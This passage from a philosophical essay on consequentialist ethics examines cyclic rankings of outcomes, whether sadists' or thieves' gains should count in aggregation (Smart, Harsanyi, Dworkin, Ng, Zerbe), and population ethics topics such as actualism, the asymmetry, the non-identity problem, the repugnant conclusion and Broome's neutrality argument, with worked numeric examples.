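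The difficulty is that the outcomes would then be ranked in a cycle. Preventing the death would be better than healing the twenty wrists, which would be better than helping the bedridden three, which would be better than preventing the death. No outcome would be best, so an instruction to bring about the best one would be useless. Temkin is willing to consider that "better than" may not be transitive, but this is a bigger problem for consequentialists than for most, since they have only the ranking of outcomes to guide them.

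Cycles among choices are less serious. Tomlin shows that even a utilitarian can face one. Suppose she must award a prize to one of three candidates, and everyone else would be happiest if A won, less happy if B won and least happy if C won. But C would be utterly miserable to lose to A in particular. In a contest between two candidates, she should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is not paradoxical, because A's victory makes C miserable only when C is the other contestant. Each possible result still has a definite total of happiness.

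The consequentialist might try to copy this by ranking healed wrists and a death the rescuer could have prevented below healed wrists and a death nobody could have prevented. That would restore an order, but the same people could have the same welfare in both outcomes, so she would have to give up welfarism. How good an outcome was would also depend on what else the rescuer could have done.

A consequentialist who restores transitivity but still refuses to add up people's wellbeing, even with extra weight for the badly off, must accept that what happens to one person sometimes affects how much another person's gain matters. Broome proved that a transitive ranking treats each person's contribution to the value of an outcome as independent of everyone else's, a property he calls strong separability, if and only if the ranking is additive. Rüger cites the theorem but cautions that it doesn't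 apply directly to the Relevance View, whose verdicts about choice aren't transitive. Average utilitarians already accept that contributions depend on one another, as the example of the hundred islanders at level zero showed, and so do people who care about equality for its own sake.

She could keep both transitivity and separability by putting serious harms in a higher class, so that no number of lesser harms could outweigh one of them and lesser harms would only break ties. But if the boundary were at 20, a single claim of 20 would outweigh any number of claims of 19, although the two are almost the same. No number of broken wrists would outweigh one person being bedridden, and a sore throat would again break a tie between two lives.

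Alternatively, she could judge outcomes by full aggregation and recommend the Relevance View to hospitals as a working rule. Patients might be frightened to learn that their doctors would let them die if enough other people had headaches, and the reaction in Oregon suggests such a policy would not last. But if nobody would ever find out, she would still have to cure the headaches rather than save the life.

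## A sadist's pleasure and a thief's gain: interests excluded for their content

Suppose a torturer performs for a crowd. The victim loses 1,000 units of welfare and each spectator gains 1. With 1,001 spectators, the gains exceed the loss by one unit, so a utilitarian who adds up every gain and loss has to approve of the torture.

A defender of the Relevance View could set the spectators' pleasure aside because a gain of 1 is too small to weigh against a loss of 1,000. But she would set aside the enjoyment of Scanlon's football fans for the same reason, and many people think there is something wrong with the sadists' pleasure that isn't wrong with the fans'. Her view also wouldn't exclude the pleasure of a lone spectator who enjoys torture so intensely that he gains 1,001 units by himself. His gain is easily large enough to count, so anyone who wants to leave it out has to object to what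 he enjoys.

### Smart's deluded sadist

J. J. C. Smart would count a sadist's pleasure. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams, Smart imagines a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and delights in the thought. He compares it with an empty universe, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. Smart prefers the universe with the deluded sadist, who is happy and has nobody to harm.

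Smart compares the disgust most people feel at this to a conditioned reflex. Children who got an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese would come to find cheese itself revolting. Similarly, people hate sadism in itself because the sadists in our universe always do harm. Smart concludes that no pleasure is intrinsically bad, but he has little interest in arguing with anyone who disagrees, because he thinks there are enough other reasons to condemn sadism in every actual case.

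Whether those other reasons are enough in the crowd case depends on how the side effects grow with the number of spectators. If the torture also frightens the neighbours, who lose 500 units in all, 1,501 spectators are needed to justify it instead of 1,001. If the spectators would have gained 0.9 units each from a football match, the torture gives them only 0.1 more, and over 10,000 are needed. A big enough crowd still justifies the torture in both cases. But suppose each spectator has a one-in-a-hundred chance of later committing an assault because of what he watched, and the assault harms someone by 200 units. The expected harm is then 2 units per spectator, twice what he gains, so no crowd is big enough. Real cruelty may well work like this, in which case Smart would condemn the torture, but only because of what the spectators might do afterwards.

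Many critics would find this beside the point. *Evil pleasure* illustrates their objection with a rape by several men. The victim's suffering always outweighs the attackers' pleasure, but each additional attacker's pleasure offsets slightly more of that suffering, even though the crime seems worse the more men take part. A utilitarian can reply that more attackers usually cause more suffering, so the total also gets worse. But she still gives the attackers' pleasure some positive weight, which is what the critics find odious.

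She could avoid this by denying that the pleasure is good for the sadist. Perhaps a man who enjoys the suffering of people like himself insults qualities he shares with them, and so cannot respect himself. She could then exclude his pleasure because it adds nothing to his welfare, without needing a moral rule about which pleasures count. But it is hard to believe that every sadist lacks self-respect, unless self-respect is defined to exclude sadists. Even if he does lose self-respect, the loss might only reduce the benefit he gets from the pleasure.

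### Harsanyi's two filters

The economist John Harsanyi gave utilitarians some of their best mathematical arguments for adding up individual utilities, but he refused to add them all. He measured people's utility by their preferences, which he filtered in two ways.

The first replaces people's actual preferences with their informed preferences, what they would want if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that won't cure it. Ron's informed preference is for a drug that will cure it. Harsanyi insists that the standard must come from Ron, because he thinks nobody has rational grounds for defining another person's interests by their own values instead of that person's.

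The second filter removes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are well informed. A spectator may know exactly what the victim is going through and enjoy it all the more. The first filter does not remove his preference, because correcting his beliefs would not change what he wants.

The second filter doesn't follow from Harsanyi's mathematical arguments. One of them is about what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anybody, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In the crowd case, she would have a 1 in 1,002 chance of being the victim and a 1,001 in 1,002 chance of being a spectator. Her expected gain from the torture would be (1,001 − 1,000)/1,002, or about 0.001 units, so she would choose it.

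Another of Harsanyi's arguments starts from the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that this principle and the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty together imply that moral value is a sum of individual utilities. Suppose a man, purely out of spite, wants a dead rival's forgotten portrait destroyed, and nobody else cares what happens to it. If satisfying his preference is better for him, the principle implies that destroying the portrait is better. But if we exclude his spiteful preference, we have no reason to destroy it. Harsanyi therefore has to filter the preferences before he applies the principle, and his theorem does not determine which utilities to include in the sum.

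This invites the objection that Harsanyi must be relying on an independent moral standard. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, raises a similar objection to the first filter. An observer who tries to see things as Paul does must choose between several possible Pauls, some reasonable and some not, and Heath thinks she can do this only by her own standards. In Ron's case, Harsanyi can fairly reply that Ron himself would change his mind once he learned which drug works, but a well-informed sadist would not change his. Heath's objection therefore seems stronger against the second filter, although he didn't aim it there.

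Harsanyi bases his answer on the reason for being a utilitarian at all. He thinks people's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards a sadist, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his toothache presumably counts as much as anyone's. But Harsanyi excludes the part of the sadist's personality that wishes others ill when defining what is good for society.

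This answer makes the exclusion less arbitrary than it first seemed. If people add up utilities because they wish everyone well, it is odd to include a wish that someone should suffer. But Smart also appeals to sympathetic and benevolent readers, and he counts the sadist's pleasure. Someone who sympathises with a spectator might be sorry about what he enjoys and still be glad that he is enjoying himself. Harsanyi therefore needs a further premise, that goodwill towards people doesn't extend to their hostile aims. This fits the spirit of his theory, but it is a moral premise that he can't derive from adding up utilities.

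Harsanyi also cannot derive the filter from the rules that a utilitarian society would adopt. He was a rule utilitarian, who thought that people should follow whichever moral rules would produce the most social utility. Those rules would surely forbid public torture, but using them to justify the filter would be circular, because social utility already depends on which preferences count. The town council's attempt to choose its list by the results was circular in the same way.

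The filter also needs a way to decide which preferences count as antisocial. Harsanyi lists resentment among them, but a woman may resent the man who robbed her and want him to go to prison, and few people would class her with the spectators. Separating her resentment from spite requires an account of what she has a right to resent. Harsanyi saw part of this difficulty. He described his exclusion as a special case of a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, which he took from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, and conceded that Nelson had offered no clear test for telling the two apart.

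### Preferences about how others fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about what other people get, whether kind or cruel. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own share of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern the shares of others. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer's interest has more influence than each theatregoer's. Racist preferences give their targets' interests less influence. If white people want scarce medicine to go to white patients, a black patient may lose the medicine to someone who needs it less.

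Dworkin thought that counting people's preferences about how others are treated corrupts utilitarianism, because how well people do then depends on how much others like or respect them. He excluded these preferences on a principle of equal concern, not for the good consequences of excluding them. A utilitarian can reply that she already treats people equally, since she gives equally strong preferences equal weight, including a racist's. Dworkin needs a more demanding idea of equality, and he can't get it from adding up preferences.

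A spectator's wish to be entertained sounds like a personal preference, but his entertainment depends on someone else's suffering. Dworkin recognised that personal preferences can depend on external ones in this way. He doubted that legislators could separate the two kinds in practice, since a vote for the pool looks the same whatever the voter's reason. This was one of his arguments for giving individuals rights that a majority cannot override.

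A right against torture rules out the show, so nobody has to decide whether the spectators' pleasure counts. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin calls such protections filters on outputs. He also argues for filters on inputs, which remove some preferences before anyone adds them up. These matter when no right is at stake. Suppose a council has two equally good sites for a bus stop, and the neighbours want the one that will annoy a family they dislike. The family has no right to a quiet pavement, but a filter on inputs would stop the council from counting the neighbours' preference.

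One of Goodin's reasons for filtering is that people have more than one set of preferences, and the ones they would defend in public are often better than the ones they act on in private. If the neighbours would be ashamed to tell the council why they prefer that site, leaving out their spite respects something else they care about. Harsanyi could accept this reason without appealing to goodwill, because the standard comes from the neighbours. But this reason doesn't apply to neighbours who are proud of their spite. To exclude that spite, the council would have to judge it by a standard they reject.

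### Counting each person's welfare once

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, offers a reason for exclusion that requires no judgment about anyone's motives. If a sum already includes everyone's welfare, adding one person's concern for another counts the other person's welfare again. In his example, one person cares only about her own welfare, and another also gives her welfare half as much weight as his own.

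| | Welfare of first person | Welfare of second person | Sum of welfare | Sum of preference scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Outcome y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

The second person's score is 8 for x (7 plus half of 2) and 5 for y (2 plus half of 6). Adding welfare favours x, but adding preference scores favours y, because the first person's welfare then counts one and a half times. The second person prefers x, so his generosity leads to a choice he wouldn't have made.

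Malice has the reverse effect. If the second person wished the first ill to the same degree, the first person's welfare would count for only half. With two such enemies it would count for nothing, and with three it would count for minus a half, so hurting the first person would improve the total.

Some economists have told Ng that people care about others only when doing so makes them happier. He replies with a story about a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons, after which you will forget everything. One button gives you enormous happiness and sends everybody else to hell. The other gives you very slightly less happiness and sends everybody else somewhere pleasant. Ng thinks most people would press the second, even though they would never have the chance to feel pleased about it or guilty about the alternative.

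Ng treats feelings about others differently. Suppose two people draw lots to decide which of them must die, and only one has relatives who love her. Most people would hope that she survives, because her relatives would suffer if she died. Their grief is additional suffering, so including it is not double counting. For this reason Ng rejects Harsanyi's blanket exclusion of external preferences. He also argues against Dworkin that a mother's sorrow over her dead child may be worse for her than starvation, and that it should not be ignored merely because it concerns someone else.

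Ng's argument therefore excludes the preference of someone who wants the victim to suffer but gets no pleasure from it. The crowd's enjoyment still counts, because the spectators are happier. If there are no side effects, Ng must approve of the torture once there are 1,001 spectators, just as Smart must. He allows that policymakers may have to ignore some external preferences in practice, even when these affect people's welfare, because counting them would have bad side effects. That reason is consequentialist, and it could also justify ignoring the spectators' enjoyment.

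His argument also assumes that happiness is the only thing good in itself. To support this, he imagines future computers that have preferences but no feelings, and says their preferences clearly wouldn't matter morally. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good in itself can deny that anything in the table counts twice, because satisfying the second person's wish for the first to do well is a separate good. In *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, Richard Zerbe (2024) likewise rejects the charge of double counting in cost-benefit analysis and sees no good reason to exclude altruism that respects what the other person wants.

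### Whether a thief's gain has standing

Economists who study crime have had a similar argument about thieves. A thief who wants a bicycle may wish its owner no harm, and would be just as pleased to find one thrown away. His preference is personal in Dworkin's sense and isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's second filter does not exclude it. Any reason to exclude his gain must come from how he gets the bicycle.

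In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted, and named criminals as a problem case alongside foreigners, illegal immigrants and fetuses. The textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* credits them with introducing the term "standing" to the field. The ways of having standing they described include taking part in the decision, having one's preferences counted, and having one's welfare counted if one can't express preferences. A criminal could thus have standing in one respect but not another. For example, an analyst might count the harm that prison does to a thief but not his pleasure in the bicycle he stole.

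Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?*, traces the argument back to Gary Becker, whose 1968 model treats crime, like pollution, as an activity that harms others. Becker measured the net harm of a crime as the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. George Stigler objected in 1970 that nobody had shown that society values what a murderer or arsonist gains, and that "society has branded the utility derived from such activities as illicit". Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that counting criminal gains is itself an ethical judgment. In their view, calling an act criminal already means judging that it has no social value, and the criminal law does more than put a price on harm.

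The decision whether to count a thief's gain affects a police budget. Suppose a stolen bicycle is worth $500 to its owner and $200 to the thief. Suppose also that each patrol costs the city $40,000 a year, and that each added patrol prevents fewer thefts than the last.

| Patrol | Thefts prevented | Benefit if the thief's gain is left out | Benefit if it is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
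| Second | 150 | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| Third | 100 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Fourth | 60 | $30,000 | $18,000 |

If the thief's gain doesn't count, preventing a theft is worth $500, the first three patrols are worth their cost, and the city should spend $120,000. If the gain counts, preventing a theft is worth only $300, so the third patrol costs more than the thefts it prevents are worth, and the city should spend $80,000. Miceli cites the same general result from Polinsky and Shavell, who note that excluding offenders' gains favours heavier penalties and a higher chance of detection.

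As with Smart's sadist, counting the wider effects may remove the disagreement. Suppose each theft also costs other people $150 in locks and worry. Preventing one is then worth $650 if the thief's gain is excluded and $450 if it is counted. The third patrol is now worth $65,000 or $45,000, and the fourth $39,000 or $27,000, so the city should pay for three patrols either way. An analyst would need good estimates to know whether this holds for a real city, but Roman and Farrell, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Crime Prevention*, describe models of offenders' gains as underdeveloped.

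Zerbe has long held that questions about standing are questions about rights. Zerbe (1991) applied this view to criminals' gains as well as to those of foreigners, whose standing was the issue in the carbon case. His 2024 paper gives a legal reason and an economic one for valuing the thief's gain at zero. The legal reason is that the criminal law gives a thief no right to keep what he takes, and cost-benefit analysis should follow the law. The economic reason is that people value what they securely own more than they would pay to acquire it, but a thief can never feel secure in his ownership. Zerbe infers from the existence of the law that society values the goods less in the thief's hands than in the owner's.

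The economic reason shows that theft is usually wasteful, but it doesn't justify valuing the thief's gain at zero. If the bicycle is worth $500 to its owner and $200 to the thief, the theft makes the two of them $300 worse off in total, which is the figure Becker would use. To count the loss as $500, Zerbe has to rely on the legal reason. That reason is a moral standard too, unless he can show that analysts who follow the law bring about better outcomes than those who count every gain.

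According to Miceli, Steven Shavell suggested that people give little value to an offender's gain if it consists in enjoying the victim's suffering, but are more willing to credit a gain such as reaching a destination on time. This would exclude the sadist's pleasure and count the time a speeding driver saves. The implication for the thief is less clear, because he doesn't enjoy his victim's loss but can't gain without causing it.

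David Friedman objects to any such sorting. He argues that if economists begin by deciding whose benefits deserve to be counted, they can't use economics to find out what the law should be, because they have already assumed the answer. Miceli develops this with an example from Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. Letting the cattle stray harms the farmer, but making the rancher keep fewer cattle harms the rancher. The offender is whichever of them lacks the legal right, so an analyst who wants to know who should have that right must count the gains and losses of both.

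Zerbe can accept much of this, because he makes an exception when the law against an activity is itself under review. A legislature considering whether to legalise a drug could count the pleasure of people who now use it illegally. His rule applies when analysts take the law as settled and ask only how to enforce it.

Unjust laws make that rule hard to accept even then. Suppose that in the 1850s an American official had asked how much to spend on catching people who escaped from slavery. The law treated them as property, so by escaping they deprived their owners of something they had a legal right to keep. If the official took that law as given, he would have had to value the freedom of those who escaped at zero, however much it meant to them. Zerbe himself says that counting what enslaved people would gain from emancipation assumes an answer to whether they have standing, and that this is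 a question for ethics, not economics.

Whittington and MacRae thought that analysts could not always resolve problems of standing but should treat them more explicitly, perhaps by working with the political community. In the bicycle example, the analyst could give the city council both columns of benefits and let it decide about the third patrol. But in the 1850s this would have done little to help people who had escaped slavery, because the politicians reading the figures answered to voters, and enslaved people could not vote.

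## A child who may never be born: whether possible people count

The hen, the dying patient and the thief all exist before anyone decides how to treat them, but a couple's possible child will exist only if they decide to have her. If they stay childless, no child will exist to complain about their decision or thank them for it. An official comparing two carbon rules can first settle whether foreigners count, but the couple's choice determines who there is to count. The same is true of an operator deciding whether to start more copies of a sentient program.

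Suppose the parents each live at a level of 50 if they have no child, and zero is again the level of a life in which good and bad balance. In one version of the case, their child would have a painful disease all her life and live at −50, and her parents would gain 5 between them from having her. In the other, the child would be happy and live at 50, and her parents would lose 5 between them.

### Five ways to count the child

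The couple could count everyone who exists in each outcome and compare either the totals or the averages. Or they could count only people who exist whatever they decide, which here means themselves. Actualists count everyone who actually exists at some time, including people not yet born, but not people who could have existed and never do.

Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends another condition. She holds that every possible person matters, but not all of a person's losses do. Someone suffers a loss in an outcome if things could have gone better for her, and the loss counts against that outcome only if she exists in it. Roberts used to call this view Variabilism and now calls it the loss distinction thesis.

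The table shows the sum of whatever counts under each condition, as if the family were the whole population, although Roberts prefers to consider people one at a time.

| Who or what counts | Child at −50, parents gain 5 | Child at 50, parents lose 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by total | Against having her, by 45 | For, by 45 |
| Everyone, by average | Against, by 50 to 18.3 | Against, by 50 to 48.3 |
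| People who exist either way | For, by 5 | Against, by 5 |
| Actual people | Depends on what they do | Depends on what they do |
| Losses where the person exists | Against, by 45 | Against, by 5 |

If only people who exist either way count, the couple in the first column should create a life of unrelieved pain because they would get a little out of it. That is a terrible answer, and few defenders of the condition would accept it, though David Heyd comes close. According to Roberts's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd thinks nobody can meaningfully compare a person's welfare with her never existing. He infers that creating even a miserable child can't wrong her, although he does not call it morally permissible.

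Averaging gives the right answer about the miserable child. In this example it counts against having the happy child because her parents would lose 5, but if their welfare were 60, it would count against having her even if they lost nothing. If everyone's welfare were −50, averaging would favour adding people at −40, since they would raise the average.

Roberts's condition avoids these results, but it relies on the comparison that Heyd rejects, between the child's life at −50 and her never existing. *Utilitarianism and Interests* offers a middle position, on which causing someone to exist can be good or bad for her but not better or worse, because if she never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse or better. Roberts had earlier taken on this argument in *Can it ever be better never to have existed at all?* (2003), because so much in consequentialist theory depends on it.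 Either position gives a reason not to create the miserable child. If her life would be bad for her, that is a reason not to create it, even if it would not be worse for her than some other state.

### A verdict that changes with the choice

Actualism sounds like common sense, since it is hard to see how someone who never exists could matter, but it implies that whichever choice the couple make, they ought to have made the other. If they have the miserable child, she is an actual person, so her −50 counts and they have made things worse by 45. If they don't have her, only their own missed gain of 5 counts, so they should have had her.

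If the child would be happy, whatever the couple do turns out to have been right. If they have her, her happiness counts and outweighs their loss. If they don't, she never exists, so only the loss they avoided counts.

The couple would therefore have to know whether they will have the child before an actualist could tell them whether they should. An actualist could instead advise them to choose whatever they could still defend afterwards. This allows either choice in the happy case, which many people would welcome, but rules out both in the miserable one.

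Roberts has another case against actualism. A man with a wellbeing of 10 could reach 12 by bringing into existence a slave with a wellbeing of 1. He could also bring the same person into existence and share what he has, so that both were at 5. If he does neither, the slave is never an actual person, so an actualist has to say that having the slave would have been better. Roberts thinks that staying at 10 is at least as good, because the slave would suffer a loss by living at 1 when she could have lived at 5. Roberts counts that loss against having the slave even though it never occurs.

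### Happy lives and miserable ones

Most people think that it would be wrong to have the miserable child but that nobody is obliged to have the happy one. Jeff McMahan named these two judgments the asymmetry. Jan Narveson had already tried to derive both from utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He later summed up his position by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

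Narveson thought that whenever a utilitarian has a duty, she must be able to say on whose account she has it. He imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. A couple who have a happy child increase the general happiness only in this way, since the child didn't exist before and so isn't happier than she was.

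Narveson explained why a miserable child is different by considering what it takes to break a duty. Under a duty to relieve suffering, people should help anyone who is suffering. They comply if they help a sufferer or if no one is suffering, and they can break the duty only if a sufferer exists. The couple therefore break no duty to a child by staying childless, but they do break one if they have a child whose misery they could have prevented only by not having her. Narveson compared this to promising, where people should keep the promises they make but don't have to make as many as possible.

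Happy children suffer too, which creates a difficulty for Narveson. A child with a welfare level of 50 will still have toothaches and disappointments that her parents could have prevented by not having her. To avoid forbidding almost every birth, Narveson would have to consider her life as a whole and let its good parts make up for the bad ones. But then her happiness counts when it offsets her own suffering, and he has to explain why any happiness left over counts for nothing.

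Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson considered this preference a matter of taste, like preferring large cities. He accepted that, on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people is morally no better than one without.

McMahan now rejects one half of the asymmetry, the claim that the happiness a child would have is no reason to create her. As Roberts reports his argument, a miserable child and a happy child both matter for their own sakes, and both have a whole life at stake. If the miserable child's suffering is a reason not to create her, the happy child's happiness should be a reason to create her.

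Roberts agrees with all of this except the last step. On Roberts's condition, the miserable child's loss counts because she suffers it in an outcome where she exists, while the happy child's doesn't because she suffers it only in the outcome where she doesn't exist. The condition is consistent and gives the two children the same moral status. A critic can still object that it restates the asymmetry instead of explaining it. Roberts answers that the distinction is natural. In Roberts's view, our parents had no obligation to create us, but once they did, they had to make things better for us rather than worse.

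She also asks whether someone who leaves a bobcat kitten to a miserable life could make up for it by bringing twenty happy kittens into existence. It seems not, which suggests that losses of existence are at least much less important than other losses, but not that they have no importance at all. Some philosophers hold a two-tier view, on which both kinds of loss count and enough losses of existence can outweigh an ordinary one. Roberts objects that they tend not to say how many would be enough. But people can believe that a broken leg is worse than a bruise without knowing how many bruises would be as bad.

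### The risk every parent takes

No couple can be certain that their child will be happy. Suppose she has a 99 percent chance of a life with welfare of 50 and a 1 percent chance of a life with welfare of −50. If her possible happiness and misery both count, the expected value of her life is 49. If only the misery counts, the expected value is −0.5, and the couple need some other reason to justify having her. Teruji Thomas discusses in general terms why the asymmetry is hard to reconcile with expected value theory.

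McMahan illustrates the problem with a plan to settle a distant planet. The planners know that a great many settlers will have good lives and a much smaller number will have lives worse than nothing. If only the misery counts, they must leave the planet empty, a conclusion even Roberts finds hard to believe.

Her solution is to consider one possible settler at a time. Each has a far better chance of a good life than of a bad one. A parent may take a similar gamble for an existing child, such as choosing a treatment that will probably transform the child's life but could ruin it. Roberts concludes that the planners may settle the planet. But she ranks the outcome with some miserable settlers below the empty planet. If there are enough settlers, the planners can be practically sure of bringing about the outcome she considers worse.

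A consequentialist will find it hard to judge the plan permissible while ranking its result so low. The solution also resembles the ex ante approach to competing claims, which allowed a rescuer to leave a million strangers at risk of death. But here the people at risk are the same people who could benefit, so the gamble is much easier to defend.

### A different child

If parents owe something only to children who end up worse off than they could have been, it is also hard to explain why a very young girl should wait to have a child. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old who decides to have a child. Suppose this child will have a welfare level of 40, whereas a child she had in her twenties would have a level of 70. Most people think she should wait. But a child conceived years later would come from a different egg, and so would be a different person.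 The child she has at fourteen can't complain that her mother should have waited, because her life is worth living and she would otherwise never have existed.

This is the non-identity problem. It challenges person-affecting views, which hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. The couple had a child whose life is bad for her, but the girl has made nobody's life bad. If only people who will exist whatever she chooses count, neither of her possible children counts.

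The problem is much larger for public policy. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, which slightly benefits everyone for two centuries, after which the quality of life falls sharply. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when they conceived. Nearly every conception would have involved a different sperm and egg, so after two centuries hardly any of the same people would exist. Pummer makes the same point about climate policy in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Someone who counted only harm to people who would exist under any policy would have to leave most of the damage in later centuries out of the social cost of carbon.

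David Boonin accepts that choices like these are not wrong if the lives are worth living. He suspects that people condemn them because low welfare usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and it is hard to remember that nobody has done so in these cases. But philosophers have been aware of this distinction for forty years, and most of them still think the community should conserve its resources.

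Roberts argues that many of these cases involve a mistake about probability. In one case, a couple signs a contract to have a child and hand him over as a slave. The child, Harry, has a welfare level of 20, and it seems that he would never have existed without the contract. But before the couple signed, the chance that this particular egg and sperm would meet was tiny, perhaps one in a billion. If they had decided to have a free child instead, the chance of getting Harry would have been about the same, and his welfare level would have been 60. His expected welfare was therefore about three times as high without the contract, so the couple did make a worse choice for him.

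This ingenious argument corrects the inconsistency of comparing Harry's certain existence after the event with his small chance of existing beforehand. A sceptic can object that without the contract the couple would have had no child at all. Roberts replies that what they would have done doesn't settle what they could have done for Harry. Her argument doesn't help with Parfit's girl, however, since the girl could not conceive from the same egg ten years later. Roberts suggests that when the drawback is unavoidable, it is less clear that anyone does wrong.

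Parfit thought it made no difference whether the better-off child was the same child who would otherwise have been born. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, one woman can improve her child's life by having treatment, and another can have a better-off child by postponing her pregnancy. If identity doesn't matter, the second woman has as much reason to wait as the first has to accept the treatment. The total view is the simplest theory that gives this result, because a life with a welfare of 70 adds more to the total than a life with a welfare of 40, whoever lives it.

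### Many lives barely worth living

The total view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. His original formulation, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), starts from a population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare level of 80, for a total of 800 billion. A trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so on the total view their existence would be better.

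A couple can face this on a small scale. Suppose they have two children, each with a welfare of 60, and could have six more, but all eight would then have a welfare of 20. The children's total would rise from 120 to 160, so the total view requires the couple to have the six children if the parents together lose less than 40. The two existing children would each lose 40 for the sake of siblings who would have missed nothing if they had never been born.

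Some philosophers still rank outcomes by a total but change what each life adds to it. Bykvist (2007) explains that John Broome subtracts a fixed critical level, set above zero, from each person's lifetime welfare. A new life then improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. If the level is 10, each of the trillion people with welfare of 1 makes the outcome worse by 9. But adding one person at −50 makes it worse by 60, and adding eleven people at 4 makes it worse by 66. It would then be better to add one person in agony than eleven whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

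Parfit (2016) tried to defend the idea that some good lives are worth more than any number of lives barely worth living, which would block the repugnant conclusion. But putting high-quality lives in a higher class creates the same difficulty as doing so with serious harms. If people's quality of life fell from 80 to 1 in tiny steps, at some step a small loss for each person would have to outweigh any increase in the number of people.

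Parfit (2017) also proposed a wide person-affecting principle, on which causing someone to have a good life benefits her, even if never existing would not have been worse for her. An outcome can be better in two ways, by benefiting people more in total or by benefiting each person more. Parfit's girl has both reasons to wait, since her later child would receive 70 instead of 40. The two reasons conflict in the case of the trillion people, who receive more in total but very little each. Parfit gives more weight to large benefits to individuals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that views of this kind do not yet include an exact way to balance such reasons. His principle also conflicts with the asymmetry, because it implies that a happy life benefits the child, which gives her parents some reason to have her.

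Giving up the asymmetry has attractions. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone now alive as happy as possible but also infertile. Suppose it raises existing people's happiness from 8 to 10 and prevents a vast number of future lives at 10. If the happiness of possible people is no reason to create them, everybody should take the pill. McMahan thinks this would be terrible, but he recognises a dilemma. A weak reason to create happy people would make the reason to avoid extinction weaker than many people believe, while a strong one would give people a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

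### The same child at 50 or at 80

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues against trying to avoid all this by treating the creation of happy people as neutral. He finds the intuition attractive but thinks it can't be right, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better.

Suppose the couple could have a child who would live at 50. They could also have the same child and, at no cost to anyone, give her a better start, so that she would live at 80. If neutral means "exactly as good as", then:

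1. Adding the child at 50 is exactly as good as adding no one.
2. Adding no one is exactly as good as adding the child at 80.
3. So adding her at 50 is exactly as good as adding her at 80.

But the child is better off at 80 and no one is worse off, so the third statement is false. Adding a person can be exactly as good as adding no one at only one level of welfare, if at any. A new life above that level makes the world better, and one below it makes the world worse.

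Roberts replies that adding a happy child is neutral only if nobody could have made her happier. When the parents could give her 80, having her at 80 is exactly as good as having no child, and having her at 50 is worse than either. So the first statement is false, and the contradiction disappears. The verdict on having her at 50 fits what many people think about parents who carelessly deprive a child of a much better life.

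The drawback is that the comparison between a child at 50 and no child depends on a third option. If the better start is no longer available, having her at 50 becomes as good as having no one, though her life is the same. A similar dependence arose when a consequentialist tried to build the Relevance View into her ranking of outcomes. The dependence seems less strange here, because the child herself has a complaint when her parents could have given her a better start.

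### Neither better nor worse

"Neutral" could also mean neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Perhaps neither choice was better, yet they weren't equally good, because slightly improving one would not have made it better than the other. If adding a child is incomparable in this way with adding no one, the couple can hold that both 50 and 80 are neutral and still hold that 80 is better than 50.

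Broome thinks that this kind of neutrality can, strangely, cancel out harm. In the example below, the numbers are invented and nobody else's welfare changes.

| Outcome | Existing man | Additional woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

C is better than B, because the woman gains more than the man loses and the worst-off person is better off. Adding the woman at 40 is neutral, so B isn't worse than A. C isn't worse than A either, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet C differs from A only in that the man loses 20 and an extra person exists. The loss is bad and the addition is supposed to be neutral, so together they should make C worse than A. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it offsets the harm to the man.

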